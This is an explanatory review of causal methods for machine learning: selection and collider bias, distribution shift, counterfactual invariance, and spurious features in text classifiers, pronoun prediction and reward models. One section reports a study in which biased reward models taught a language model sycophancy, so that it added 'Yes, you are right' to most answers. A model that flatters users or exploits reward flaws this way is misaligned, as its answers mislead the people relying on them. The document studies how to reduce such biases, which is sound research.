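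One of their results requires that the logarithm of the probability density is a polynomial, as it is for a normal distribution, and that each kind of unit either always or never enters the dataset. A polynomial's values over any interval determine it everywhere, so the visible part of the distribution determines the missing part. If a dataset contains only comments above a certain toxicity score, for example, the distribution below the cutoff can be calculated from its shape above the cutoff. The result also requires that there are no unmeasured confounders and that every kind of unit could have received either treatment. The method does not apply to yes-or-no outcomes, and the selected data can't confirm that the assumed shape continues below the cutoff.

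When neither outside data nor such assumptions are available, *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* recommends calculating how large the bias might be. The result depends on guesses about selection, which may be subjective or borrowed from other studies. In the dataset above, 71% of comments that mention a group are toxic, compared with 53% of those that don't. Suppose the analyst believes that, in both groups, toxic comments were between 5 and 20 times as likely to enter the dataset as harmless ones. Dividing the odds of toxicity by 5 gives true rates of 33% and 18%, and dividing by 20 gives 11% and 5%. Comments with a mention are more often toxic throughout this range, but the difference could be from about 6 to 15 percentage points.

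## Does a predictive model need the same adjustments as a causal estimate?

A classifier estimates P(y | x), the distribution of the label among units with the same inputs, not P(y | do(x)). As long as it is used on the population it was trained on, any variable that carries information about the label can improve its predictions, whether that information comes from a cause, an effect, a common cause or an open collider path. Adjustment becomes useful for prediction when the population changes, and the right adjustment depends on which part of the causal graph has changed.

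### Predictors that a causal analysis would leave out

Suppose 30% of a platform's comments are toxic, and a classifier must find them from user reports. Organised reporting campaigns target 20% of comments, regardless of toxicity. Users report 90% of targeted comments, toxic or not. Among the other comments, they report 80% of the toxic ones and 5% of the harmless ones. The causal graph is toxicity → report ← campaign.

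| Inputs | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (call every comment harmless) | 70% |
| Campaign | 70% |
| Report | 79.2% |
| Report and campaign | 86.4% |

Knowing whether a campaign targeted a comment doesn't help the classifier predict toxicity by itself, but it does help the classifier interpret a report. Among reported comments, 30% of the targeted ones are toxic, compared with 87% of the others. This gap would be collider bias in a study of whether campaigns provoke toxic comments, but using it raises the classifier's accuracy by seven percentage points.

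The Markov blanket of a label is the smallest set of variables that makes all others irrelevant for predicting the label. In a causal graph without hidden common causes, it consists of the label's parents, its children and the other parents of its children. The campaign belongs to the blanket because it is another parent of the report. *A greedy feature selection algorithm for Big Data of high dimensionality* notes that, under broad conditions, a Markov blanket solves the feature selection problem for prediction, and that faithfulness makes the blanket unique.

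A classifier that relies on the label's effects can lose accuracy if those effects change. If the platform hides its report button, and users then report only 20% of toxic comments outside campaigns, the two-input classifier's accuracy falls from 86.4% to 72%. More frequent campaigns would affect it less. If they targeted three in five comments, the accuracy of the classifier that uses only reports would drop to 56.6%, but the two-input classifier would still give correct probabilities, because P(toxic | report, campaign) doesn't depend on how common campaigns are.

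*Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* (Piccininni, Konigorski and colleagues, 2020) examined how causal graphs could guide the choice of predictors for medical risk models. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes their approach as using only causes of the outcome as predictors, because the probability of a consequence given its causes stays the same across settings. But in the example above, this rule would leave the classifier with no inputs, because neither reports nor campaigns make a comment toxic.

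### A confounder as an input

Giving a classifier a confounder as an extra input is different from adjusting for it. In the earlier example of the two forums, 40% of politics comments and 10% of cooking comments were toxic, and politics comments mentioned identity groups more often. For a politics comment with a mention, there are three possible predictions:

- 34%, from the mention alone, which is P(y | x)
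- 40%, from the mention and the forum, which is P(y | x, z)
- 25%, from the mention with adjustment for the forum, which is Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The next table gives the mean squared error of each kind of prediction, with a toxic comment counted as 1 and a harmless one as 0. The second column of figures shows the error when the forums have swapped their rates of mentions, and the last column shows it when they have swapped their rates of toxicity instead.

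| Prediction from | Same platform | Mentions swapped | Toxicity swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 0.179 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
| Mention and forum | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.255 |
| Mention, adjusted for forum | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.188 |

Adjustment gives the worst predictions on the original platform because it discards the information a mention gives about the forum, but its error stays the same after either change. Using the forum as an input gives the best predictions while the forums keep their toxicity rates and the worst once those rates swap. It also requires the forum to be available for every new comment.

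### Text classifiers with back-door adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, applied back-door adjustment to text classification, for confounders that developers can observe in the training data but not when the classifier is in use. Their method learns P(y | x, z) from the text and the confounder, then averages over P(z) at prediction time. They used the adjustment to make predictions robust and did not suggest that words cause the label.

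The classifier was a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. Its inputs were the presence or absence of each word, plus two extra inputs for the confounder. Once the extra inputs account for part of the label, putting weight on words that merely reflect the confounder improves the fit less, so the penalty keeps those words' coefficients smaller. Multiplying the extra inputs by ten strengthens this effect.

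In one task, a classifier predicted whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta drew training and test sets from 6,000 users, varying the share of men who were New Yorkers from 10% to 90% separately in each set. When the two shares were very different, the stronger adjustment was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression, with accuracy rising from 60% to 81% in one setting. When the shares were equal, adjustment lowered accuracy by about 2 points at most.

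Discarding training examples until gender and city were unrelated worked about as well on Twitter. It did much worse on film reviews, where the label was sentiment and the confounder was whether the film was horror. Only 18% of the films were horror, so balancing the data left few examples, and accuracy was about ten points below that of the other methods.

In the Canadian Parliament data, the classifier had to infer a member's party from speeches, and the confounder was whether that party was in government. The relationship between party and government status reversed naturally, because the Liberals governed in the earlier parliament and the Conservatives in the later one. At first, government status determined party exactly in the training data, so positivity failed and adjustment could do little. With five examples from the later parliament, discarding data was 5 to 15 points ahead of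 the other methods. The stronger adjustment overtook it once 58 such examples were available.

In a follow-up, *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) had only error-prone predictions of the confounder and found the standard adjustment ineffective, the same problem that noisy proxies cause for effect estimates. They estimated how the true confounder relates to the label, then changed the predicted values to match that relationship. A second follow-up, *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018), extended the tests to six datasets, including cases with several confounders and natural shifts, and stressed controlling only for variables that really are confounders.

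### Causes and effects of the label

Whether a classifier still works after the population changes depends partly on whether its inputs cause the label or the label causes its inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, called the first case causal prediction and the second anticausal prediction. Recognising handwritten digits is anticausal because the intention to write a 7 produces the image. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that many classifiers turned out to solve anticausal problems.

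In text datasets, the causal direction between text and label depends on how the label was produced. A comment's text causes an annotator's judgement of it, but a star rating causes the review's text if the reviewer set out to justify the rating.

Schölkopf and colleagues assumed that the mechanism producing an effect is independent of the distribution of its cause. In a causal problem, where a model predicts an effect y from its cause x, P(y | x) should then stay the same when P(x) changes. In an anticausal problem, where a model predicts a cause y from its effect x, P(x | y) should stay the same when P(y) changes, but P(y | x) will generally change.

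The assumption also implies that unlabelled data should help only in some problems. Unlabelled examples improve the estimate of P(x), but in a causal problem P(x) carries no information about P(y | x). Schölkopf and colleagues checked this against published results on 31 regression datasets. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets that they judged anticausal (p = 0.0156, the smallest value their test can give with seven datasets). On the nine that they judged causal, there was usually little improvement (p = 0.65). This supports the hypothesis, but the samples are small, the classification was subjective, and a non-significant result on nine datasets does not rule out a benefit.

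### Covariate shift and label shift

A selection variable can produce the same two kinds of change. If every arrow into S starts at the inputs X, then P(y | x) is the same in the dataset as in the target population and only the mix of inputs differs, which is called covariate shift. The correct prediction for each input has not changed, so a sufficiently flexible model with enough data needs no correction. A simpler model may fit common training inputs well and rare ones badly. Developers can then weight each training example by P(x) / P(x | S = 1), so that training favors accuracy on inputs that are common in the target population. Weighting fails if some of the target population's inputs never appear in the training data.

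If every arrow into S starts at the label, each class looks the same in the dataset as in the target population, and only the classes' shares differ. This is label shift, which Schölkopf and colleagues call prior probability shift. The earlier Bayes' rule correction for selection on the outcome also works for a classifier's predictions:

P(y | x) ∝ P(y | x, S = 1) × P(y) / P(y | S = 1)

where the results for all labels must add up to one. Suppose a developer trains a toxicity classifier on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, and it assigns a comment an 80% chance of being toxic. The odds are 4 to 1. If only 8% of comments on the platform are toxic, the developer multiplies the odds by 0.08/0.92, and the probability drops to 26%.

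The correction requires the share of each class in the target population, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. If a classifier flags 90% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones, and it flags 27% of the platform's comments, the toxic share q satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.27, so q is 10%. The method works only if different class shares would produce different distributions of inputs. If the classifier flagged both classes at the same rate, its overall flag rate would not depend on q.

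If X and Y both have arrows into S, neither correction is valid in general, and the developer again needs selection probabilities or external data.

When the population itself changes, the direction of causation determines which correction applies. Suppose the share of toxic comments doubles because people write more insults, while annotators judge insults the same way as before. The text causes the label, so P(y | x) is unchanged and the classifier needs no correction. Multiplying its odds to reflect the higher share would count the increase twice. But if a classifier diagnoses a disease from the symptoms it causes, and the disease becomes twice as common, the same symptoms now indicate the disease more often. In that case, the label-shift correction of multiplying the odds is right.

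### Counterfactual invariance

Sometimes developers know which attribute a classifier should ignore. They can run a stress test that changes only this attribute, for instance by replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" in a restaurant review, and check whether the prediction changes. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute A if

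f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for all values a and a′

where X(a) is the text that would have existed if A had been a. Ordinary datasets don't contain such pairs of texts, so Veitch and colleagues worked out which independence every invariant predictor must show in the data that developers do have.

W is the part of the text that A does not affect. An invariant predictor can use only W, so its predictions must be independent of A whenever W is independent of A. In the table, U is a hidden common cause and S is the selection variable.

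| Direction | What links the label Y and A | Path between W and A | Predictions must be independent of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding, selection or both | W ← Y ← U → A, or W ← Y → S ← A | given the label |
| Text causes label | Confounding but not selection | W → Y ← U → A | outright |
| Text causes label | Selection but not confounding, and the association is purely spurious | W → Y → S ← A | given the label |

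When the label causes the text, conditioning on the label blocks both paths. For example, a film's star rating affects the wording of a review, and horror films may get lower ratings than romantic comedies.

When the text causes the label, the label is a collider on the confounded path. For example, readers vote on whether a review is helpful after reading it. People who buy books may write more positive reviews and be more willing to vote "helpful", so product type confounds sentiment and helpfulness. W is still independent of sentiment until someone conditions on helpfulness.

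Conditioning on the label closes the path through S that selection opens. This case also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that the rest of the text does not help predict the label once W and A are known. If A also influenced the label through another part of the text, conditioning on the label would open that path. When the text causes the label and both confounding and selection are present, the theorem gives neither constraint.

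If A is a protected attribute such as sex or race, fairness researchers say that predictions satisfy demographic parity when they are independent of A, and equalised odds when they are independent of A given the label. The two conditions are generally incompatible. Suppose Y = 1 for 70% of texts with A = 0 and 30% of those with A = 1. A classifier that flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in both groups satisfies equalised odds. But it violates demographic parity, because it flags 62% of texts with A = 0 and 38% of those with A = 1.

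Invariance can also protect a classifier when the population changes. Veitch and colleagues consider populations that share a causal graph and label distribution and differ only in how confounding or selection links Y and A. The best invariant predictor in the training population is then also the best one in the others. When the text causes the label, this result requires the association between Y and A to be purely spurious. It also requires either no confounding or, if there is confounding, no selection and additive effects of W and the confounder on the label.

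An invariant predictor may still do worse than another predictor, because it ignores every part of the text that A affects, even parts that help prediction everywhere. A model can also satisfy the right independence without being invariant, because its predictions for individual texts could change with A while their overall distribution stays the same.

### What happens with the wrong constraint?

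Veitch and colleagues imposed each independence by adding a penalty during training. The marginal penalty measures how much the distribution of predictions differs between values of A, and the conditional penalty measures that difference within each label. They applied both penalties to BERT, a 2018 language model that was then a standard basis for text classifiers.

In one test, models predicted whether an Amazon clothing review had a high star rating, which was treated as a cause of the text. One of two meaningless suffixes was added to the words "the" and "and", and the suffix matched the label in 30% of the 13,315 training reviews. Swapping the suffixes afterwards showed whether a model had learned to use them. With the conditional penalty, which suits this graph, the swap changed as few as 1.4% of predicted labels, with little loss of accuracy. With the marginal penalty, it changed at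 least 2.8%, and strong penalties severely reduced accuracy.

They also trained models to ignore the sentiment of real reviews, and tested them by swapping positive and negative adjectives. When the models predicted helpfulness, where the text causes the label, the marginal penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. When they predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, where the label causes the text, the conditional penalty reduced sensitivity, but the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than with no penalty. A likely reason is that the classifier has to detect the attribute to satisfy the marginal penalty, as in the numerical example, where it can equalise 62% and 38% only by treating the two groups differently.

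The matching penalty also gave the best results when the population changed. Sentiment and label agreed in 30% of the training reviews. On a test set where they agreed in 80%, the unpenalised helpfulness classifier did worse than chance. Models with the matching penalty kept much more of their accuracy, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training set. The researchers had created the association by subsampling reviews or by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative ones, so they knew which penalty should work best. A developer using a dataset from elsewhere has to work out which penalty to use.

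### Tests on reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied both penalties to reward models in *Beyond Reward Hacking*. These models learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers, and the scores then guide its further training. Their causal graph implies the marginal penalty, but they also tried a conditional one, computed separately for preferred and rejected answers.

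To study sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test questions. The marginal penalty reduced that share to 63% and the conditional penalty to 20%. In nine tests, the researchers filtered reviews so that positive ones always mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The conditional penalty left less bias than the marginal penalty in eight of them, but its accuracy on film reviews was only 55% to 69%, versus 85% to 90% for the marginal penalty. In a test of demographic discrimination based on existing preference data, the marginal penalty had the better overall score.

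These results broadly fit Veitch and colleagues' theory, although the study was not designed to test it. In the sycophancy test, the label determined where the phrase appeared, and in the review tests, the association came from selection. The theory recommends the conditional penalty in both cases. Human preferences in existing data are judgements of a text, so the theory favours the marginal penalty for them if selection plays no part.

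*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. The resulting rewards depended less on an answer's length and its agreement with the user than rewards from other methods did.

### Using several environments instead of a causal graph

Invariant risk minimisation, a method from 2019, uses training data that developers have divided into environments, such as different websites. It searches for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment, so it should discard a spurious correlation whose strength varies between them. It doesn't require a causal graph or a label for the attribute.

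In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of a spurious correlation matters. They created misleading features in three text datasets by making the label affect the feature, introducing a confounder, or selecting which examples to include. The correlation between feature and label differed in strength between two training environments and reversed in the test data. The table shows test accuracy with ordinary training, followed by accuracy with invariant risk minimisation.

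| Source of the correlation | Helpfulness of book reviews | Topic of news articles | Genre of film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label | 12% → 67% | 42% → 80% | 15% → 73% |
| Confounding | 50% → 64% | 24% → 70% | 62% → 69% |
| Selection | 54% → 72% | 76% → 84% | 21% → 70% |

The method helped in all nine cases, but it lowered accuracy by 2 to 12 points on data resembling the training set. Grunenwald and colleagues conclude that the source of the correlation matters less than whether it varies between environments. If the correlation is equally strong in both environments, the method does no better than ordinary training.

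The test suited the method because the researchers varied the misleading correlation and kept everything else stable, including the share of each class. They also trained only a final layer on top of a fixed language model. Earlier benchmarks with naturally occurring environments showed no consistent advantage.

Two further tests used more realistic associations. The first used biographies in which gender predicted profession, but the association reversed at test time. Average accuracy across ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%, although the researchers still controlled the strength of the association by resampling. The second test inserted actors' names into film reviews. A mild penalty raised accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%, while a penalty ten times as strong greatly reduced the names' influence but lowered accuracy to 70.4%. Actors' names already carry meaning for a language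 model, so suppressing them may also remove useful information.

### Variables that a language model cannot see

Reweighting for covariate shift assumes that P(y | x) is the same in both populations. For a text classifier, x is only a numerical representation of each text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that the populations may differ in something that the representation leaves out, or that was never in the text, such as who wrote it. Reweighting then gives the wrong estimate of the model's average loss in the target population.

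They show that the bias of a standard correction, which combines weights with a model that predicts the loss, is at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Developers can estimate σ, the typical error in predicting the loss from the representation, and ν, which grows as the weights become more uneven. The other three factors describe the omitted variables. C_Y measures how much they would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely these two contributions are related. As with the bias from learned representations described earlier, an omitted variable causes bias only if it matters for both the outcome and the weights.

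Nobody can observe the last three factors, so developers have to assume a plausible value for their product. If σ is 0.5, ν is 1.2 and that product is 0.1, the bias is at most 0.06, so a model with an estimated loss of 0.30 could have a true loss of up to 0.36.

Lin and colleagues applied this to GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on altered versions of those problems. GPT-4.1 had probably seen the originals in training. The standard correction overestimated performance on the altered problems, especially those that required different reasoning. When the researchers computed the weights with older language models, ν stayed close to 1, its value when all weights are equal, as it would if the original and altered problems were almost alike. ν was much larger when they used GPT-4.1's own representation. Nearly equal weights therefore don't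 establish that a shift is small, because the representation may have failed to capture it.

Lin and colleagues also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss instead of the estimated loss. On sentences with emotion ratings, where the writer's intended emotion differed between the training and target data, the gain in performance peaked at an assumed product of about 0.8. For hate-speech classifiers trained on Reddit and tested on Gab, another social network, it peaked at about 0.06. Larger values eventually made performance worse in both cases. They could locate these peaks because they had labels from the target population. When such labels are unavailable, they recommend comparing the model's representation with a richer one, or deleting some known features and measuring how much the estimates change.

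## What have causal graphs explained in language datasets and language models?

About half of the people born in 1801 were girls, but a Wikipedia biography of someone born that year is probably about a man. McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, uses this contrast to explain how a language model could learn that dates predict gender, although they do not in the population. In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2024), McMilin draws the explanation as a single path:

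X ← W → S ← G → Y

Y is a pronoun the model has to fill in, and X is the text around it. G is the gender of the person in the text, W is something unrelated to gender, such as a date or a country, and S is 1 if the text entered the training data. When W is the date, both W and G affect S, because men and women had less equal opportunities to appear in the written record in 1801 than in 2001. S is therefore a collider, and the model is trained only on texts with S = 1.

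Suppose a man born in 1801 was nine times as likely as a woman born that year to have a biography, and a man born in 2001 is one and a half times as likely. Women then account for 10% of the biographies from 1801 and 40% of those from 2001. If the ratio were nine at both dates, women would still be underrepresented, but the date would not predict gender. The explanation therefore works only if women's disadvantage changed over time.

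### A toy model of selection

McMilin illustrates the mechanism with a simulation. W and G are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. A unit enters the dataset only if W + G, plus some noise, exceeds 20. About 4% of units should enter under these equations, though McMilin gives about 5%.

In one version, X is W plus noise and Y is G plus noise, so X contains no cause of Y. X and Y are unrelated in the full population, but their correlation is −0.66 among the selected units. In the other version, G also affects X, and X affects Y. Selection then barely changes the slope of a regression of Y on X, which is 1.79 in the population and 1.76 among the selected units.

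McMilin concludes that selection has a visible effect when the text contains no cause of the pronoun. The graph supports this for a text that states the person's gender, because conditioning on that text fixes G, the middle of the fork S ← G → Y, and so blocks the path. Selection can still have an effect when the text only hints at gender. In the toy model, X happens to contain almost exactly the sum that determines selection. If W counted twice as much in X, selection would cut the slope from 1.50 to 0.92, even though X would still cause Y.

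### Dates, countries and pronouns

To look for the association in real models, McMilin wrote 3,000 sentences that mention only a person's stage of life and a date or country, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and "In Mali, ___ will be an adult." The 30 dates ran from 1801 to 2001. The 20 countries were the ten lowest-ranked and ten highest-ranked for gender equality by the World Economic Forum in 2021. McMilin left out old age because elderly populations often have unequal numbers of men and women.

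The models ranged from BERT to GPT-4 Turbo Preview, the latest version of GPT-4 in February 2024. In the BERT and GPT families, female pronouns generally became more likely as the date got later or the country ranked higher. This association changed little in strength across a thousandfold range of model sizes. Later training stages, especially training on human feedback, affected it more. The association was weakest in BART and UL2, two model families that learn from several kinds of fill-in task, but they also differ from the others in architecture and training data.

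### Could something other than selection explain the pattern?

McMilin assumed the selection mechanism and never observed it. At least two other graphs predict the same results. English writers long used "he" for a person of unspecified sex, so older texts could contain more male pronouns regardless of whom they were about. The date would then affect the pronoun without any selection of people. Topic could also be a confounder that links dates and countries to pronouns, if sentences that mention 1801 or Iraq come disproportionately from writing about war and government, and such writing mentions men more often.

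The selection of biographies or web pages also doesn't easily explain the influence of later training. Some of the association may come from the examples and ratings that developers add at that stage, or the later training may change how strongly a model expresses what it has already learned.

Counting pronouns in a training corpus could help distinguish these explanations. The association should disappear in texts about named individuals if the generic "he" is responsible, and among texts on the same topic if topic is responsible. Selection of the kind McMilin describes should leave an association in both sets of texts.

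Whether the association is an error depends on the model's task. A model that fills gaps in Wikipedia articles should use the date, because the date predicts gender there, but the same prediction is wrong for a randomly chosen person.

### Detecting sentences that leave gender open

McMilin did not try to correct the association. In the graph, S and Y remain connected given X, so by Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem, the population's P(y | x) cannot be recovered from the selected data alone. McMilin (2022) considered reweighting with outside sources such as census data, but concluded that the only weight that would make gender independent of date is zero. With that weight, a developer would have to discard every gendered prediction a model makes from gender-neutral text.

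The outside information is simple in this case, since about half of people are women at any date. Recognising which sentences leave gender open is harder. To do this, McMilin's method adds an early date and a late date to the same sentence and compares the model's pronoun probabilities. If they differ by more than 0.5 percentage points, the method classifies the sentence as leaving gender open.

McMilin tested this on an extended version of Winogender, a set of sentences about people in 60 occupations. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man, so it should be "he". If the sentence ends "would be on vacation next week", the pronoun refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown. A simplified test used sentences about one person, such as "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time", and versions without the word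 "female". The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on sentences that specify the person's gender and sentences that don't, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Model | Winogender | Simplified test |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| GPT-3.5 after human feedback | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 0.70 | 0.86 |

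With GPT-4, the method raised no false alarms on Winogender but detected only 24% of the sentences that leave gender open. McMilin suggests that Winogender may have been in the later GPT models' training data, which could have weakened the effect of dates. These models are more than two years old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The causal explanation does not easily account for the results from RoBERTa-large, a 2019 relative of BERT. On the simplified test, the date changed the model's predictions by more than the threshold in 61% of the sentences that state the person's gender. According to the graph, this should not happen if the model makes full use of the word "female". Either RoBERTa-large does not make full use of it, or some of the association between the date and the pronoun arises by another route.

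### Annotators as a selection mechanism

The people who write examples for a dataset can also introduce selection. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, model this as rejection sampling. An annotator thinks of an example from an unbiased distribution, in which a given word is equally common in both classes. If the word appears with the label 0, the annotator discards the example with probability r and thinks of another. For every example with the word and the label 1, there are then 1 − r with the word and the label 0, so

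P(Y = 1 | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

The word predicts the label correctly 67% of the time at r = 0.5 and 91% of the time at r = 0.9. On a causal graph, the word and the label both have arrows into S. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the deviation from 50% easier to detect but does not remove it.

Gardner and colleagues test each word by comparing p̂, its observed share of one label, with the share p₀ that it would have if it carried no information:

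z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs. They applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With three equally common labels, p₀ is one third. Because they tested 28,000 words, they required a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times then needs a 57% share of one label to count as an artefact, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

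A great many words exceeded the threshold. Some, like "nobody", were almost enough to predict the label, but the test also picked out common words with small deviations, such as "for", "to" and "near". Earlier searches ranked words by strength of association alone and missed many of these.

Models appear to learn the weaker associations too. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model's predicted probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z-scores for that label than for the words with the lowest. The difference was 2 points for a model trained on a dataset about a hundredth of the size. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

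The test detects an association but doesn't identify its source. SNLI's annotators knew which label they were writing for, and someone asked to contradict "A man is sleeping" may write "Nobody is sleeping". The causal graph would then have an arrow from label to word, and no examples would have been rejected. Gardner and colleagues present rejection sampling as an approximation of the outcome, not a theory of how annotators think.

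Their analysis also suggests that when people edit a biased dataset by making small changes to existing examples and relabelling them, the changes should flip the label about half the time. This result assumes that edits to different words are independent, which is unrealistic for language, but it fits two existing collections of edits. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the median word had a flip rate of 43%, and most artefacts were absent from the edited examples. In a set of film reviews, every edit flipped the label, and the artefacts showed no clear improvement. Hiring more annotators helps only to the extent that their biases differ, and shared instructions can bias them all in the same direction.

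### Is every association with a single word spurious?

Gardner and colleagues argue that, in a test of language understanding, any association between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature carries information about the label. Even "amazing" should not predict a positive review, because it can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence. They accept that the word is useful if the goal is only to classify reviews, but they worry that a model can score well on a test by using such words without understanding how sentences combine them.

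Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a miniature language whose sentences have three parts, such as "the pizza", "turned out to be" and "delicious". The verb phrase and the adjective cause the sentiment, but the food does not. An association between one part and the sentiment can arise in three ways:

1. Reviewers may like pizza more than sushi, so that "pizza" predicts a positive sentence.
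2. Negation may be more common in negative sentences than in positive ones, or the reverse, so that "isn't" predicts the sentiment.
3. Negation may occur in fewer than half of all sentences, so that the adjective predicts the sentiment.

If positive and negative sentences are equally common and 10% of each contain a negation, then 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. The three parts would all be uninformative only if exactly half of the sentences in each class contained a negation. Natural datasets are unlikely to meet this condition, and a larger grammar would add more such conditions.

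The adjective would still affect the label in such a dataset. Replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" would reverse the sentiment of every sentence, but the reversals in plain and negated sentences would cancel out, so the adjective would not predict the label on its own. The faithfulness assumption rules out this kind of exact cancellation. The label is counterfactually invariant to the food, even when the food predicts it, but not to the adjective.

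Eisenstein therefore treats an association as necessary but not sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense. Someone who knows the task has to decide which associations would not hold in other data. This approach is a better guide for building a robust classifier, since removing the information in "delicious" would also remove much of the evidence about sentiment. Gardner and colleagues' standard still makes sense for a test set that models should not be able to solve with shortcuts. Their z-test is useful for both purposes because it lists candidates, and a causal graph can then help to separate words like "pizza" from words like "delicious".

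### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction with two probabilities. For a feature and a given label, the probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that example's label to the given one. When the label is the sentiment of a film review, a director's name has a low probability of both, so it is irrelevant. The word "not" often has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so a model should use it, but only in combination with other words.

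The distinction matters for data balancing, which means resampling a dataset until a feature no longer predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs similar to SNLI. They added "!!" to some examples as an irrelevant feature. They used word overlap between the two sentences as a necessary feature, because replacing a shared word usually changes whether one follows from the other. They balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other.

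With the punctuation, models performed similarly on both groups. With word overlap, models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially when the second sentence followed from the first, even though overlap had not predicted the label in training. A likely reason is that the two groups require different knowledge, which balancing cannot add if the remaining examples lack it. For example, knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes vocabulary, while inferring that someone in northern Canada lives in a cold place takes knowledge of the world.

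Joshi and colleagues found that deleting a necessary feature from a model's internal representation did more damage than deleting an unnecessary one. Removing information about word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the pairs that contradicted the usual pattern, while removing information about punctuation had little effect.

Necessary features also make robustness harder to measure. HANS, a test set for reliance on word overlap, contains sentence pairs in which the second reuses words from the first but does not follow from it. RoBERTa-large got 56% of these right, compared with 94% of similar pairs from MNLI. The low score partly reflects unfamiliar grammar, because HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences.

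These experiments compare one artificial irrelevant feature with one natural necessary feature. Punctuation at the end of a sentence is also much simpler than word overlap, which may account for some of the difference. Estimating the two probabilities also takes a lot of work, because people have to relabel altered examples.

McMilin argues that balancing cannot remove the influence of date on a model's pronoun predictions, even though date is an irrelevant feature. This is true of adjustments made to the model's learned probabilities without outside information. But a developer who could label every training text by date and gender could weight the texts so that women made up half of the people at each date, which would remove the association between date and gender if selection depended only on those two variables. The obstacle is the cost of labelling an enormous corpus.

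### Length in preference data

Reward models have the same difficulty with the length of an answer. People tend to choose longer answers, so developers often treat length as a spurious feature. But some questions need a long answer, so length is not simply irrelevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators prefer the longer answer. The direction of the bias can also vary. In the mathematical tests in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores.

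One remedy is to add training pairs that separate a superficial feature from quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated feature is always rejected, but this requires a list of the features to target. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't need such a list. In its causal graph, only attributes such as accuracy and relevance affect an answer's true reward, while length and formatting are only correlated with it.

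One method for training reward models uses a language model to rewrite answers, improving or worsening one relevant attribute at a time. It also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Since neither answer helps with that question, the reward model learns to ignore their remaining differences. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on safety and reasoning by up to 13.2% and 7.2%. The method's causal graph has no arrow from length to reward, so it does not describe questions for which a longer answer is better.

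### The user's aim as a confounder

Preference data can also contain ordinary confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that the same people often write the prompts and judge the answers. A medical expert may ask about specialised topics and also prefer technical answers. The user's background or aim is then a common cause of the prompt and the preference. A reward model may learn the expert's preference for technical answers as a general rule about medical questions.

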